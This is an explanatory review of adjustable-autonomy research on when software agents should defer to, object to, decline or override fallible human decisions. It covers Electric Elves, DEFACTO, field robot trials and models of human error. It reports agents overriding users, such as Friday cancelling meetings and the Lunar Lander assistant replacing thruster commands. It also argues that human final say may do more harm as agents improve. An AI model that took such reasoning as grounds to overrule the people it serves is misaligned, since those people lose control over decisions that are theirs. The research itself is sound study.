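# Human error and disagreement in adjustable autonomy: how agents model fallible people and when they should overrule them

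## What adjustable autonomy is and what it assumed about people

Adjustable autonomy is an arrangement in which control over decisions can pass between a person and a software agent or robot while they work on a task together. Researchers took it up in the late 1990s for space missions, oil refineries, remotely operated robots and office software. The software in these settings could make some decisions alone but not others, so it needed a way to determine when to involve a person. The same need arises with newer software that turns a user's high-level goal into a plan and then acts on it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) discusses this newer software.

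### Terms, and four ways to answer a doubtful order

Suppose Ana is on her way to the airport in a car that can steer itself and choose routes. The car's software is an agent, meaning that it takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Ana and the software form a human-agent team because both are working towards her catching the flight. Choosing between the tunnel and the bridge is a decision, and handing the other party the right to make it is a transfer of control. A party's world model is what it believes about the roads and what will happen if the car takes either one. Ana's and the software's world models differ because she thinks the tunnel is clear, while the software has received a closure notice, which may be out of date.

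A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of choice over time. Its states describe the situation at each moment, such as the car's position and the minutes left before check-in closes. Its actions are the options available in each state. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state (such as a 0.7 chance that the bridge is moving freely), and rewards are numbers that measure how good the results are. Solving an MDP yields a policy, a rule that gives the action for each state that leads to the highest total reward on average. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

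Ana now tells the car to take the tunnel. If the software defers, it drives into the tunnel. If it objects, it tells her about the closure notice and leaves the choice with her. If it declines, it refuses to steer towards the tunnel but takes no other action, so she can still take the wheel and drive there herself. If it overrides her, it takes the bridge. These differences matter because the software may be the one that is wrong, and the consequences depend on which response it chose. A wrong objection wastes half a minute, while a wrong override could make Ana miss her flight on a route she had rejected. Even declining, which looks cautious, has consequences in a moving car, because the car passes the junction while the software does nothing.

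The question of when an agent should overrule a person is older than most of the research on adjustable autonomy. In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni took up Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot must put protecting humans above obeying them, and asked when an agent should prevent a person from harming herself. Planning research in the following years mostly dealt instead with who should make a decision.

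### A model of who should decide, and when

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe formally stated that problem. Their example was Electric Elves, a group of software office assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. The project page, USC/ISI's *Electric Elves*, lists about 15 agents, nine of them proxies for nine people. Each proxy was called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. It could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user to give a talk, order lunch and track the user's movements through a GPS device. The most frequent and most troublesome decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time.

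Scerri and colleagues describe such a problem with a tuple, a list of six items:

$$\langle A, \alpha, \rho, \asymp, d, E \rangle$$

Here $A$ is the agent, Friday. The joint activity $\alpha$ is the meeting, and $\rho$ is Friday's role in it, getting its user there at the scheduled time. The coordination constraint, written $\asymp$, is that everyone should turn up together. The decision $d$ is whether the user will attend as scheduled, and $E$ is the set of parties who can make that decision, namely the user and Friday.

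In earlier designs, the agent made a single choice to either act alone or hand the decision to a human and wait. Some designs made it hand over the decision when its uncertainty was high, others when a mistake could do serious harm. Scerri and colleagues replaced this single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence written as a string of letters. Under H, the agent gives the decision to the human and waits indefinitely. Under A, the agent decides. Under HA, it asks the human, waits for a limited time and then decides itself if no answer has come. D is a change in the coordination constraints that gains time but has a downside, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes. Under ADAH, the agent first tries to decide by itself. If it can't do so in time, perhaps because other tasks are using its computing power, it postpones the meeting and tries again. If it still has no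 decision, it asks the human and waits.

Choosing between strategies takes four quantities. The first is the expected quality of each party's decision, $EQ(t)$, which can change as information comes in. This is an average: the value of every decision the party might make, weighted by the probability of its making that one. A party that errs often, or whose errors are expensive, has a low expected quality. Next comes $P_\top(t)$, the probability density of getting an answer at time $t$. The cost of waiting, $W(t)$, covers what the rest of the team loses while nobody has decided. And each D has a size, $D_{value}$, and a price, $D_{cost}$. For a strategy $s$ without a D, the expected utility is

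$$EU_s = \int_0^\infty P_\top(t)\,\bigl(EQ_{c}(t) - W(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

where $c$ is whoever has control at time $t$. The formula takes every moment at which a decision might arrive, works out what a decision at that moment would be worth after subtracting the cost of the wait, and averages over all of them. If the agent uses a D at time $\Delta$, the waiting cost from then on accrues as though the clock had gone back by $D_{value}$. The term $W(t)$ then becomes $W(\Delta) + W(t - D_{value}) - W(\Delta - D_{value}) + D_{cost}$.

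In an invented example, the user's answer has an expected quality of 10, Friday's own guess has a quality of 6, and each minute of delay subtracts 1 because colleagues are waiting. If Friday guesses at once (strategy A), the result is 6. Friday could instead ask the user, wait up to five minutes, and guess if she hasn't answered (HA). If she answers in time 90 per cent of the time, and takes two minutes on average when she does, this strategy gives 0.9 × (10 − 2) + 0.1 × (6 − 5) = 7.3, so Friday should ask. If she answers in time only 60 per cent of the time, it gives 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2, so Friday should guess at once. Asking is better when the chance of a timely answer is above about 71 per cent. The user's judgement is the same in both cases, and she loses the decision in the second because she is slow to answer. In practice, slowness was the human failing that the model mostly dealt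 with.

The differences are larger in the published figures, which use a penalty for waiting that grows exponentially. For a small meeting with the user in her office, where replies took five minutes on average, A scored 14.8 and HA scored 41.9. Asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277. Adding a postponement before the agent took over raised HA's score only from 41.9 to 42.05, and lowered it from 31.4 to 28.0 when the user was away from the department. Replies then came over a handheld device and took an hour on average, so the delay would inconvenience everybody and probably still bring no answer.

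Scerri and colleagues also derived a general rule that the agent should eventually take back control if, at some point, the expected loss from waiting any longer is greater than the difference in quality between the person's decision and its own. They then modeled the scheme as an MDP. Its state records who has control, whether anyone has answered and the time, and its actions are to transfer control, change the coordination constraints or wait. The version for meetings had 2,800 states per meeting and ruled out a fourth postponement.

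### Electric Elves in the office

Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) recall in *Electric Elves*, a retrospective on what went wrong in the project, that they designed it to study coordination among software agents and did not expect adjustable autonomy to be a problem. The first version learned decision trees, sets of if-then rules, from each user's past choices. When it had learned to ask the user, it waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. One user's Friday then cancelled a meeting with the division director. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced a choice. A third put off the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, and Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

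The software made all four mistakes, and none resulted from a user's bad order. This probably influenced the model that followed, because its designers had spent months watching agents make foolish decisions for competent people. The MDP version did much better. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users saw about half of their meetings delayed, and the agents usually made half or more of those delays without asking. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the earlier serious failures happened again, and that most remaining errors were minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too soon. They were assessing their own system, partly as its users, and they concede that because user feedback is subjective, it is hard to tell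 whether the system's decisions were the best available.

Users also wanted guarantees, so the researchers let them set safety constraints. A user could forbid or require Friday to enter certain states or take certain actions. Some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. Others insisted on making certain decisions themselves, for instance when they were in the office at the time of the meeting and knew they would answer. If constraints rule out every action in a state, the agent must also avoid that state and any earlier action that might lead to it. Ten constraints pooled from all the users eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the MDP the researchers tested.

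The algorithm compares plans by prohibitions first, then by requirements, and then by expected utility, so it never breaks a prohibition it can keep, however much the team would gain. The authors reasoned that users may know more than the designer about how well and how promptly they themselves decide. That is plausible for a researcher who knows her own habits, but a constraint is itself a human decision made in advance, and the algorithm doesn't test whether it is wise. If a user forbids Friday to act alone around meeting time and then loses her phone, her colleagues have to wait. The method can find constraints that contradict each other and notify the user, which is a very limited form of objection.

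### Infallible people or final decisions

*RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) presented a planner that adds a step for resolving disagreements between a person and an agent. The researchers had seen human advice sometimes make a team perform worse in disaster simulations, and they complained that planning for adjustable autonomy had so far "assumed the infallibility of human decisions". Tambe was also an author of the 2002 model, so the criticism applied partly to his own work.

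The general model of adjustable autonomy allows for human error. Scerri and colleagues state that an agent that transfers control has no guarantee about when the answer will come or how good it will be, and their definition of expected quality includes the chance of a mistake. If a person's expected quality is constant and no higher than the agent's, then under the formula, asking is never the better choice, because it can only add delay.

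In the MDP for the deployed Electric Elves system, however, the researchers assumed that a user's response, if one came, would be "correct". If a user asked for a 15-minute delay, they assumed she would be on time for the rescheduled meeting, although people who ask for 15 minutes can need longer. The charge that the earlier work treated people as infallible therefore fits the implementation reasonably well, and perhaps this is what Schurr and colleagues had in mind. But they also describe that work differently in the same paper. They write in one passage that it gave each party's decisions some average quality, which is not infallibility, and in another that it treated a decision as final.

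In the 2002 MDP, any response from a party with control is final. It leads to a terminal state, where the process stops, and that party's answer becomes the decision. The reward is the party's expected quality at that time, regardless of the answer. Suppose a user replies at 2:55 that she will be at the three o'clock meeting, while her GPS device shows her forty kilometres away. The abstract model assigns this answer the same value as any other answer from her at 2:55.

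A more detailed version of the MDP comes close to representing a disagreement. It has separate entries for what the team expects and what the agent expects, as when the user has moved a meeting to 3:15 but the agent expects her to arrive at 3:30. That gap lowers the reward and can push the agent towards another delay, but the agent has no action for telling the user that her estimate looks wrong. The ideas for future work include an agent that makes a decision the user can reverse, but not one that can reverse the user's decision. St. Amant's *Resolving conflicts in collaborative human-computer interaction* (1999) had already described simple ways of managing conflict between people and software, drawn mainly from research on user interfaces. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe stated their criticism more accurately in a 2009 paper on their planner, where they wrote that the earlier methods lacked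 a check on a decision once someone had made it.

The invented example illustrates the difference between assuming a person is perfect and treating her decision as final. The user's expected quality of 10 could mean that her answers are always right and always worth 10, or that she is right nine times in ten, with right answers worth 12 and wrong ones worth −8 (0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 8 = 10). Friday can treat these two users alike when choosing whom to ask and lose nothing. Once it has an answer, though, checking gains nothing if the user is perfect, while catching and correcting every mistake by the other user would raise the average from 10 to 12, minus the time spent checking and the damage done when Friday "corrects" a right answer.

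## Experiments in which human input helped or harmed the team

The quality of real people's decisions depends on the task, how much of it they can see and what else they have to attend to, unlike that of the imaginary user who is right nine times in ten whatever she is doing. Researchers have therefore compared teams with and without a person directing them. The person sometimes helped the team and sometimes harmed it, occasionally within the same experiment.

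### Firefighting with DEFACTO

Before Schurr, Marecki and Tambe built RIAACT and tested it with a simulated human, they worked with real people on DEFACTO, a system for training officers who command at large fires. Its designers planned for a scenario in which a shoulder-fired missile brings down an airliner near Los Angeles International Airport and starts fires across a neighbourhood. The city's fire department was then training its commanders with a photograph projected on a screen, while firefighters taken off duty acted out the scenario by radio. DEFACTO replaced those firefighters with software that gave each simulated fire engine a proxy, much like Friday in Electric Elves. The proxies assigned engines to fires together.

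*The DEFACTO System* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) compared four strategies for assigning tasks. Under H, the human made every assignment. Under $A_T$, the team of agents made them all. Under AH, each agent acted on its own and passed to the human any task it couldn't perform immediately. Under $A_TH$, each task went to the whole team of agents first, and to the human only if none of them could take it.

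Three volunteers acted as commander. Each completed three runs for every combination of team size (4, 6 or 10 engines) and strategy (the three that involved a human). The 27 runs lasted 15 minutes each and, with training, took each person about nine hours. The fires started in the same places every time. The score was the number of buildings saved, and each published figure is an average of three runs.

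With 4 engines, the agents alone saved about 50 buildings, and the strategies that involved a human did better. With 10 engines, the agents alone beat all of those strategies for two of the three volunteers. The agents alone also improved each time they gained engines. In contrast, the second and third volunteers' teams saved fewer buildings with 6 engines than with 4 under both AH and $A_TH$, although their scores recovered with 10. These results contradicted a 2003 study in which some of the same researchers had concluded that human involvement always helped.

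The researchers had expected the autonomous team to overtake the human eventually. Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, in *The Future of Disaster Response*, a companion paper on the same experiments, give a model of why. For a team of $|AG|$ agents facing $|\Delta|$ tasks over $T$ time steps, the expected utility of full autonomy is

$$EU_{A_T} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(|AG|\cdot EQ(t) - \bigl(|\Delta| - |AG|\,t\bigr)\Bigr)$$

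Each agent handles one task per step with quality $EQ(t)$, and the team is penalized one unit per step for every unfinished task. When a human takes over, her decisions have a higher quality, $EQ_H$, but she starts later, so penalties for all the waiting tasks build up in the meantime. She can also make good use of only $|AG_H|$ of the agents, a number that grows with the team but levels off below a limit specific to her.

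Suppose, ignoring losses from waiting, that her decisions are worth 5 per engine and the software's are worth 3. If she can keep three of four engines usefully busy, she produces 15 and the software produces 12. But if she can manage only five of ten, she produces 25 and the software produces 30, even though her judgement is as good as before.

### The dip at six engines

This model can't explain why two people did worse with 6 engines than with 4. It assumes that $EQ_H$ stays constant while $|AG_H|$ rises, so extra engines might help little but should never make performance worse. To find which assumption had failed, Schurr and colleagues estimated how many engines each person was using effectively. They divided the person's total orders by the number of orders the autonomous team gave per engine. The result was about the same for 4 engines as for 6, which could explain why performance would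 level off but hardly why it dropped sharply.

In most cases, the volunteers gave about as many orders with 6 engines as with 4. Under AH, the second volunteer gave 146 orders with 4 engines and 144 with 6, and the third gave 133 and 136. Under $A_TH$, the second volunteer's total rose from 109 to 120. The researchers describe the totals as comparable, but the third volunteer's orders under $A_TH$ fell by half, from 116 to 58, which may well have contributed to the dip in that case.

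The number of engines sent to each fire changed more consistently. In this simulator, several engines put out a fire sooner and more reliably than one does. With 6 engines, people working under AH and $A_TH$ sent fewer to each fire on average than with 4, so they seem to have spread the team too thinly. Schurr and colleagues conclude that the decisions were worse. They found this pattern by searching the same runs that had produced the dip, and they don't explain why two extra engines would lead people to fight more fires at once.

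If they are right, the finding is a problem for their advice on choosing a strategy. They suggest testing a person under H with about 4 engines, comparing her score with the autonomous team's, and using the result to decide how much to involve her in larger teams. But a test with 4 engines would have overestimated how well two of these three people perform with 6. The 2002 model lets expected quality vary with time, but expected quality also has to vary with the size of the job.

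A study of three volunteers is enough to refute the claim that human involvement always helps, but it can't show how often involvement does harm, at what team size the harm usually begins, or whether experienced fire officers would make the same mistake. The published results include no significance tests and no measure of variation among the three runs behind each average, so chance may explain part of the dip. Each volunteer also fought the same fires 27 times, and practice could have raised some scores more than others.

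The volunteers were also working from a flat map. DEFACTO had a three-dimensional view that let a commander look at a fire from street level, but the researchers left it out of these runs so that skill at navigating it wouldn't affect the scores. In a separate test, Schurr and colleagues showed 20 people who knew the University of Southern California campus a map with two buildings on fire and asked them to assign engines. After seeing the same scene in the three-dimensional view, 90 per cent changed their assignments. The researchers don't report whether the new assignments were better, and some people may have changed theirs because they took being asked again as a hint that they should. Still, if seeing the street would change a commander's decision, the flat map probably leaves out something relevant.

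### Robots on a real search course

A field study in Australia reached a result more favourable to the human. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) analysed 16 missions by the robots of Team CSIRO Data61. The team came second on a tie-break in the 2021 final of the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to find robot teams that could search tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces. Four of the missions were hour-long cave runs, all with an operator, so the comparison with full autonomy comes from the other twelve. These were half-hour runs on an outdoor course in Brisbane, six with an operator in charge and six without.

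In each run, three or four robots searched for 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets, drills and a mannequin standing in for a survivor. A find counted only if the team identified the object correctly and reported its position to within five metres. In the human-led runs, the operator could steer a robot by joystick, give it a destination or mark areas for the team to search first. In the autonomous runs, nobody directed the search, but the operator still reviewed the robots' detections and submitted the correct ones, because the detectors produced too many false alarms to be used without him.

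| Measure, over six runs each | Human-led | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time to first find | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to submission | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

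The operators steered by joystick for only about two minutes per run on average. Much of their contribution was to get robots past places where the autonomy failed. In two cases, one operator understood something about the site that the robots did not. On one course, an added obstacle left a narrow gap, and the autonomous team never properly searched the area beyond it. In the matching human-led run, the operator got a robot through. On a later course, he stopped sending robots into a playground once the team had explored it, because he could tell it was dangerous for them. He said that a legged robot could catch a foot between big rocks on that course, and that the robots' sensors were too coarse to detect the danger.

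The advantage shrank on easier ground. In the last pair of runs, both teams found all 16 objects, and the autonomous team finished four minutes sooner. The operator thought its robots had covered the course faster than he had. While watching an earlier autonomous run, he had been sure that the robots' routes would leave them short of time, but they finished comfortably. "I think I predicted incorrectly," he said. If he had been in control, he might have redirected robots that were doing well. He also recalled a cave run outside the experiment in which operators who distrusted the autonomy took control and rolled the robots, damaging them.

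One operator also had no direct way of learning that a robot's motor had failed, and found out only when he noticed that the robot hadn't moved. Using the joystick took all of an operator's attention, so he couldn't help a second robot in difficulty until he had finished with the first. Both operators rated the human-led runs as more demanding. The table shows that the robots' finds were also handled more slowly in those runs, which in a real search would keep survivors waiting longer.

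The design makes some of these differences hard to interpret. Robinson and colleagues used two operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, and always held the human-led run on a course before the autonomous one. The operator had therefore already seen the objects when he reviewed the autonomous team's detections, which may have helped him confirm them faster. The order is less likely to explain the extra objects found in the human-led runs, since it would tend to favour the autonomous team. But nine more finds over six pairs of runs with two expert operators is limited evidence about operators in general.

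### Sharing control of 200 searchers

In DEFACTO and the Brisbane runs, the researchers fixed the form of human involvement in advance. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, studied who should be able to change it during the work. Their participants supervised 200 simulated robots searching a wilderness for five missing people. Clues from each missing person's backpack were scattered nearby among hundreds of irrelevant objects, and the supervisor had to judge everything the robots found. Robots with high autonomy chose their own areas and searched them coarsely. With lower autonomy, they searched wherever the supervisor sent them and then waited for instructions.

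Hardin and Goodrich compared three conditions that differed in who could change the robots' level of autonomy. In one, only the robots could. In another, only the supervisor could, and the researchers use "adjustable autonomy" only for this condition. In the third, called mixed initiative, both could. In an experiment with 12 participants, the number of missing people the teams found did not differ significantly between conditions. For the next experiment, with 18 participants, the researchers slowed the robots and halved their chance of spotting an object so that human judgement would matter more. They concede that the new figures were less realistic.

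Robots that alone controlled their level of autonomy now did worst. They covered almost 90 per cent of the ground, but 400 of the 455 objects they found were irrelevant. Teams whose supervisor could concentrate the search on promising areas covered much less ground but found more of the missing people. Human direction helped in this experiment partly because the researchers had given the robots poor sensors. It may help outside the laboratory for the same reason, since robots' sensors can be poor there too.

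When only the supervisor could change the level of autonomy, robots stood idle 18 per cent of the time. Some supervisors were too busy to give new orders, and others hadn't noticed that a robot had finished. Supervisors also took 923 time steps on average to judge an object, compared with 550 under mixed initiative and 163 when they had nothing else to do. Teams found about as many missing people under mixed initiative as under the supervisor alone, but mixed initiative gave a higher estimated probability of success, about 57 per cent. It let the supervisor direct some robots while the rest kept searching.

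Supervisors gained little from extra information. In half the trials they had a map that shaded five likely search areas, four of them correct. Mixed-initiative teams had a 57.5 per cent probability of success with the map and 56.9 per cent without it. Hardin and Goodrich noticed that supervisors often sent robots on long journeys when much closer ones were free, and they suggest that these poor assignments cancelled out any benefit from the map.

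### Judging when to trust the agent

These experiments involve few people and particular machines, so a broader average is useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The pooled measure, Hedges' $g$, is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

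Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is demanding because it assumes that somebody knows in advance whether the person or the AI is better at the task. A team that doesn't know may still reasonably use both, but if it does know, the average result supports leaving the task to the better one.

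For adjustable autonomy, the average matters less than whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people were better, combining them with the AI improved on both ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own ($g = -0.54$). People had the final say in over 95 per cent of the systems, so in most of these experiments the person decided whether to follow the AI's suggestion.

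In one experiment, an AI was right 73 per cent of the time at each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer were right 69 per cent of the time. At classifying images of birds, the figures were 81 per cent and 90 per cent. If the AI was equally accurate on the cases that people saw, giving them the final say lowered accuracy by four percentage points in the hotel task and raised it by 17 points in the bird task. That would mean people spoiled more of the AI's answers than they corrected in the hotel task, and corrected more than they spoiled in the bird task.

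Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's answer, and the figures fit this. Showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence made no significant difference on average, but the type of task did. Combinations lost ground when people chose among fixed options, and did better when people created something such as text or images. Results varied enormously between experiments, and much of that variation remains unexplained.

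The DEFACTO results follow the same pattern, though they come from only three people. With 4 engines, human direction did better than full autonomy, and $A_TH$ did better still. With 10 engines, involving two of the three people lowered the score below that of full autonomy.

The experiments in the meta-analysis end in June 2023, and about 85 per cent of the results come from choices among fixed options. We therefore can't determine from them how people perform alongside the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, which can carry out long tasks on their own. If the split by ability holds for such agents, giving people the final say will do more harm as the agents improve, because the agents will outperform people at more tasks. The pooled results also provide very little evidence about teams in which the software can object to a person's decision or overrule it, because so few of the experiments gave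 it that power.

People can sometimes judge well when to hand over control. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016), 23 people guided a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one stretch, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser sensor, which impaired its navigation. In another, participants had to compare pictures of rotated objects while the robot was moving. Participants who could switch freely between the joystick and autonomous navigation took 414 seconds on average, against 430 with the joystick alone and 484 with autonomous navigation alone. They had 0.57 collisions per run, about as few as with autonomous navigation alone and far fewer than the 2.43 with the joystick alone.

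These participants had trained with both problems until they could finish a course without a collision. The problems never occurred together, and each was fairly easy to recognise because either the robot was navigating badly or the person had a stack of pictures to compare. DEFACTO's volunteers had no comparable signal that they were sending too few engines to each fire.

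## Models of a person who makes mistakes

To warn DEFACTO's volunteers about this, the software would have needed a model of the person in command. Such a model uses facts about her and her situation to calculate the probability of each decision she might make. The simplest models consist of one number per person. The most detailed describe her beliefs, how she reasons and whether she is paying attention. A more detailed model can predict more kinds of error, but estimating it takes more data.

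### Averages and records of past errors

The 2002 model by Scerri and colleagues can represent each person by one number, the average quality of her decisions. This helps an agent decide whom to ask, but not which of her answers to check. If the average comes from small jobs, it also won't reflect errors that appear only in larger ones, such as the dip at six engines.

One improvement is to keep separate records for each kind of task. Sellner, Heger and colleagues (2006), in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, did this for three robots that built a square frame out of beams and connectors, with a human operator on call. ("Sliding autonomy" is their name for adjustable autonomy.) For each task, the software recorded how often the robots and each operator succeeded, and how long their successes and failures took. It also recorded how many attempts had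 already failed, because one failure was a good predictor of another.

The software used these records to decide who should try next. Suppose the robots have failed $i$ times at a task and the operator $j$ times. Let $p_i$ be the robots' chance of succeeding on the next attempt, and let $T_i^{+}$ and $T_i^{-}$ be the average times that a success and a failure take. The expected time to finish if the robots try next is

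$$R_{i,j} = p_i\,T_i^{+} + (1-p_i)\bigl(T_i^{-} + \min(R_{i+1,j},\,H_{i+1,j})\bigr)$$

where $H$ is the matching figure for the operator. The minimum is there because, after a failure, the software again picks whoever should finish sooner.

In an invented example, a robot succeeds on 75 per cent of first attempts. A successful attempt takes two minutes and a failed one takes four. The operator always succeeds and takes five minutes. If the robot goes first and the operator steps in after a failure, the task takes 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (4 + 5) = 3.75 minutes on average. This is less than five, so the robot should try. If its success rate after one failure is only 30 per cent, making a second attempt before calling the operator would take another 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (4 + 5) = 6.9 minutes on average, so it should call the operator immediately.

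For novices, Sellner and colleagues replaced the average with a prediction from a learning curve. A logarithmic curve predicted how long a novice's next attempt would take better than a straight line or the other curves they tried. Performance usually levelled off after 15 to 20 attempts at a task. Their model did not include workload, so the software could ask one operator for help with several tasks at once and then wait while she handled them one by one.

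Estimating an error rate also takes a lot of data. Two errors in 20 decisions is a rate of 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 per cent. With 20 errors in 200 decisions, it narrows to between 6 and 15 per cent. An agent that divides those 200 decisions among ten kinds of situation has only 20 for each. Somebody also has to establish which decisions were errors. That is easy when a beam jams, but if Ana takes the bridge to the airport, nobody finds out how long the tunnel would have taken.

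### Boltzmann-rational choice

An agent with no record of a particular kind of decision can still make predictions from what is at stake. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often than worse ones, according to the formula

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,Q(a'))}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value of option $a$, including everything that follows from it, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best option. Suppose the bridge is worth 10 to Ana and the tunnel 7.5. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, so she takes the bridge with probability 0.50. That probability rises to 0.62 at $\beta = 0.2$ and 0.92 at $\beta = 1$.

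Unlike a flat error rate, the formula makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. If the tunnel were worth nothing, Ana would avoid it with probability 0.88 even at $\beta = 0.2$. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews two justifications for the formula. One is that it adds as few assumptions as possible to what the observed behaviour implies (it is the "maximum entropy" distribution). The other is that working out which option is best takes effort, so a sensible person sometimes stops early. Other models of random error are also plausible. In random-utility models, which market researchers often use, a person always picks the option that looks best to her, but her estimate of each option's value contains a small random error.

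The agent estimates $\beta$ by finding the value that makes the person's past choices most likely. If Ana takes the bridge on 62 mornings out of 100, the estimate is ln(62/38)/2.5, or about 0.2. This calculation assumes that the bridge is better for her by 2.5. If it is better by only 0.5, the same 100 mornings give a $\beta$ of about 1. An unreliable person who cares a lot about the route and a reliable one who hardly cares would make the same choices, and an agent that confuses them may obey too much or too little.

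The formula is also sensitive to how the agent lists the options. Adding nine more routes as poor as the tunnel lowers the predicted chance that Ana takes the bridge from 0.92 to 0.55 at $\beta = 1$, although she may never consider those routes. A single $\beta$ also models her as equally reliable everywhere. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces it with a function $\beta(s)$ of the state, so a driver can be reliable on roads she knows and erratic in an unfamiliar city.

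The Boltzmann model fails more seriously when people repeat a mistake. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is better. On the fifth day, the model still predicts route B with high confidence because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, it predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing. Their alternative applies the exponential formula to whole policies, in which the probability that a person has policy $\pi$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta J(\pi))$, where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward the policy earns on average. Observing the person's actions then updates these probabilities,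 so four days on route A are evidence that the person will take it on the fifth. Given less than three minutes of play from each person, this method predicted moves nearly as well as a model trained by imitation on a separate set of human recordings.

This is good evidence that people's errors are often habits. But Laidlaw and Dragan knew what the players were trying to do, because the game sets the goal. Their model also still assumes that people are fairly close to the best policy. They tested robots that used the model, but only with simulated partners. These robots worked better than ones that used the ordinary Boltzmann model, but giving them a memory of their partner's earlier moves made little difference.

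### Reasoning well from a false world model

A person who takes a poor route every day may be choosing sensibly based on a false belief. Ana, for example, may take the tunnel because she believes it is clear. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assumed that people choose roughly as the Boltzmann formula predicts, but that the values in the formula come from people's beliefs, possibly false, about what their actions will do.

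To estimate those beliefs, the researchers record what a person does in tasks with known goals, then search for the transition probabilities that would make her actions most likely. A single task is not enough, because a belief that each action leads straight to the goal would explain anything she did. Several tasks with different goals rule out many such explanations. The researchers can also require the estimated beliefs to stay fairly close to the real physics.

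Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most of them found it very hard. Their actions made more sense if the game ran slower than it did, and they seemed to be underestimating gravity. Reddy and colleagues used this estimate of how players thought the game worked to build an assistant. It takes the player's command, calculates where she expected the command to take the craft, and fires whichever thruster will take it there. With this help, people landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the craft did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

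The assistant overrides the player's choice of thruster while deferring to her about where to go. That is reasonable only if its estimate of her intention is right. The successful landings suggest the estimate was usually good enough, but they are weaker evidence that people had false beliefs about gravity. A player who understands the physics but presses the buttons late would also seem to be playing a slower game. Reddy and colleagues accept a similar possibility, that people know how the world works but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too hard. The assistant may help in all of these cases, but teaching the player about gravity would help only if her beliefs about it were false.

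The method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed while the agent is learning them. The models of the game's physics had at most seven adjustable numbers. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applies a similar approach to decision-makers who see only part of their situation. Researchers can use it to test, for instance, whether an animal wrongly assumes that two independent sources of food are connected.

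### Biases and changing states of mind

People also make bad decisions even when their beliefs are accurate. *Limited or Biased* (2022) models investors in financial markets and separates random errors from biases, which systematically push decisions away from the best option. A model of a bias has to specify how the person turns her beliefs and goals into a choice.

Hyperbolic discounting is a standard example. Under it, a benefit of size $A$ that arrives after a delay $D$ has a present value of $A/(1+kD)$, where $k$ measures impatience. Suppose $k = 1$ per hour, and Ana values an extra hour in bed at 6 and an unhurried journey, which would come an hour later, at 10. The evening before, when the extra sleep is eight hours away, it is worth 6/9 = 0.67 to her and the journey is worth 10/10 = 1, so she sets an early alarm. When it rings, the sleep is worth 6 and the journey 10/2 = 5, so she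 turns it off.

This error needs unusual treatment, because giving Ana more facts in the morning won't help. An agent might do better to ask her the evening before and hold her to her answer, somewhat as users of Electric Elves constrained their agents. But that assumes her evening preference is the one to respect.

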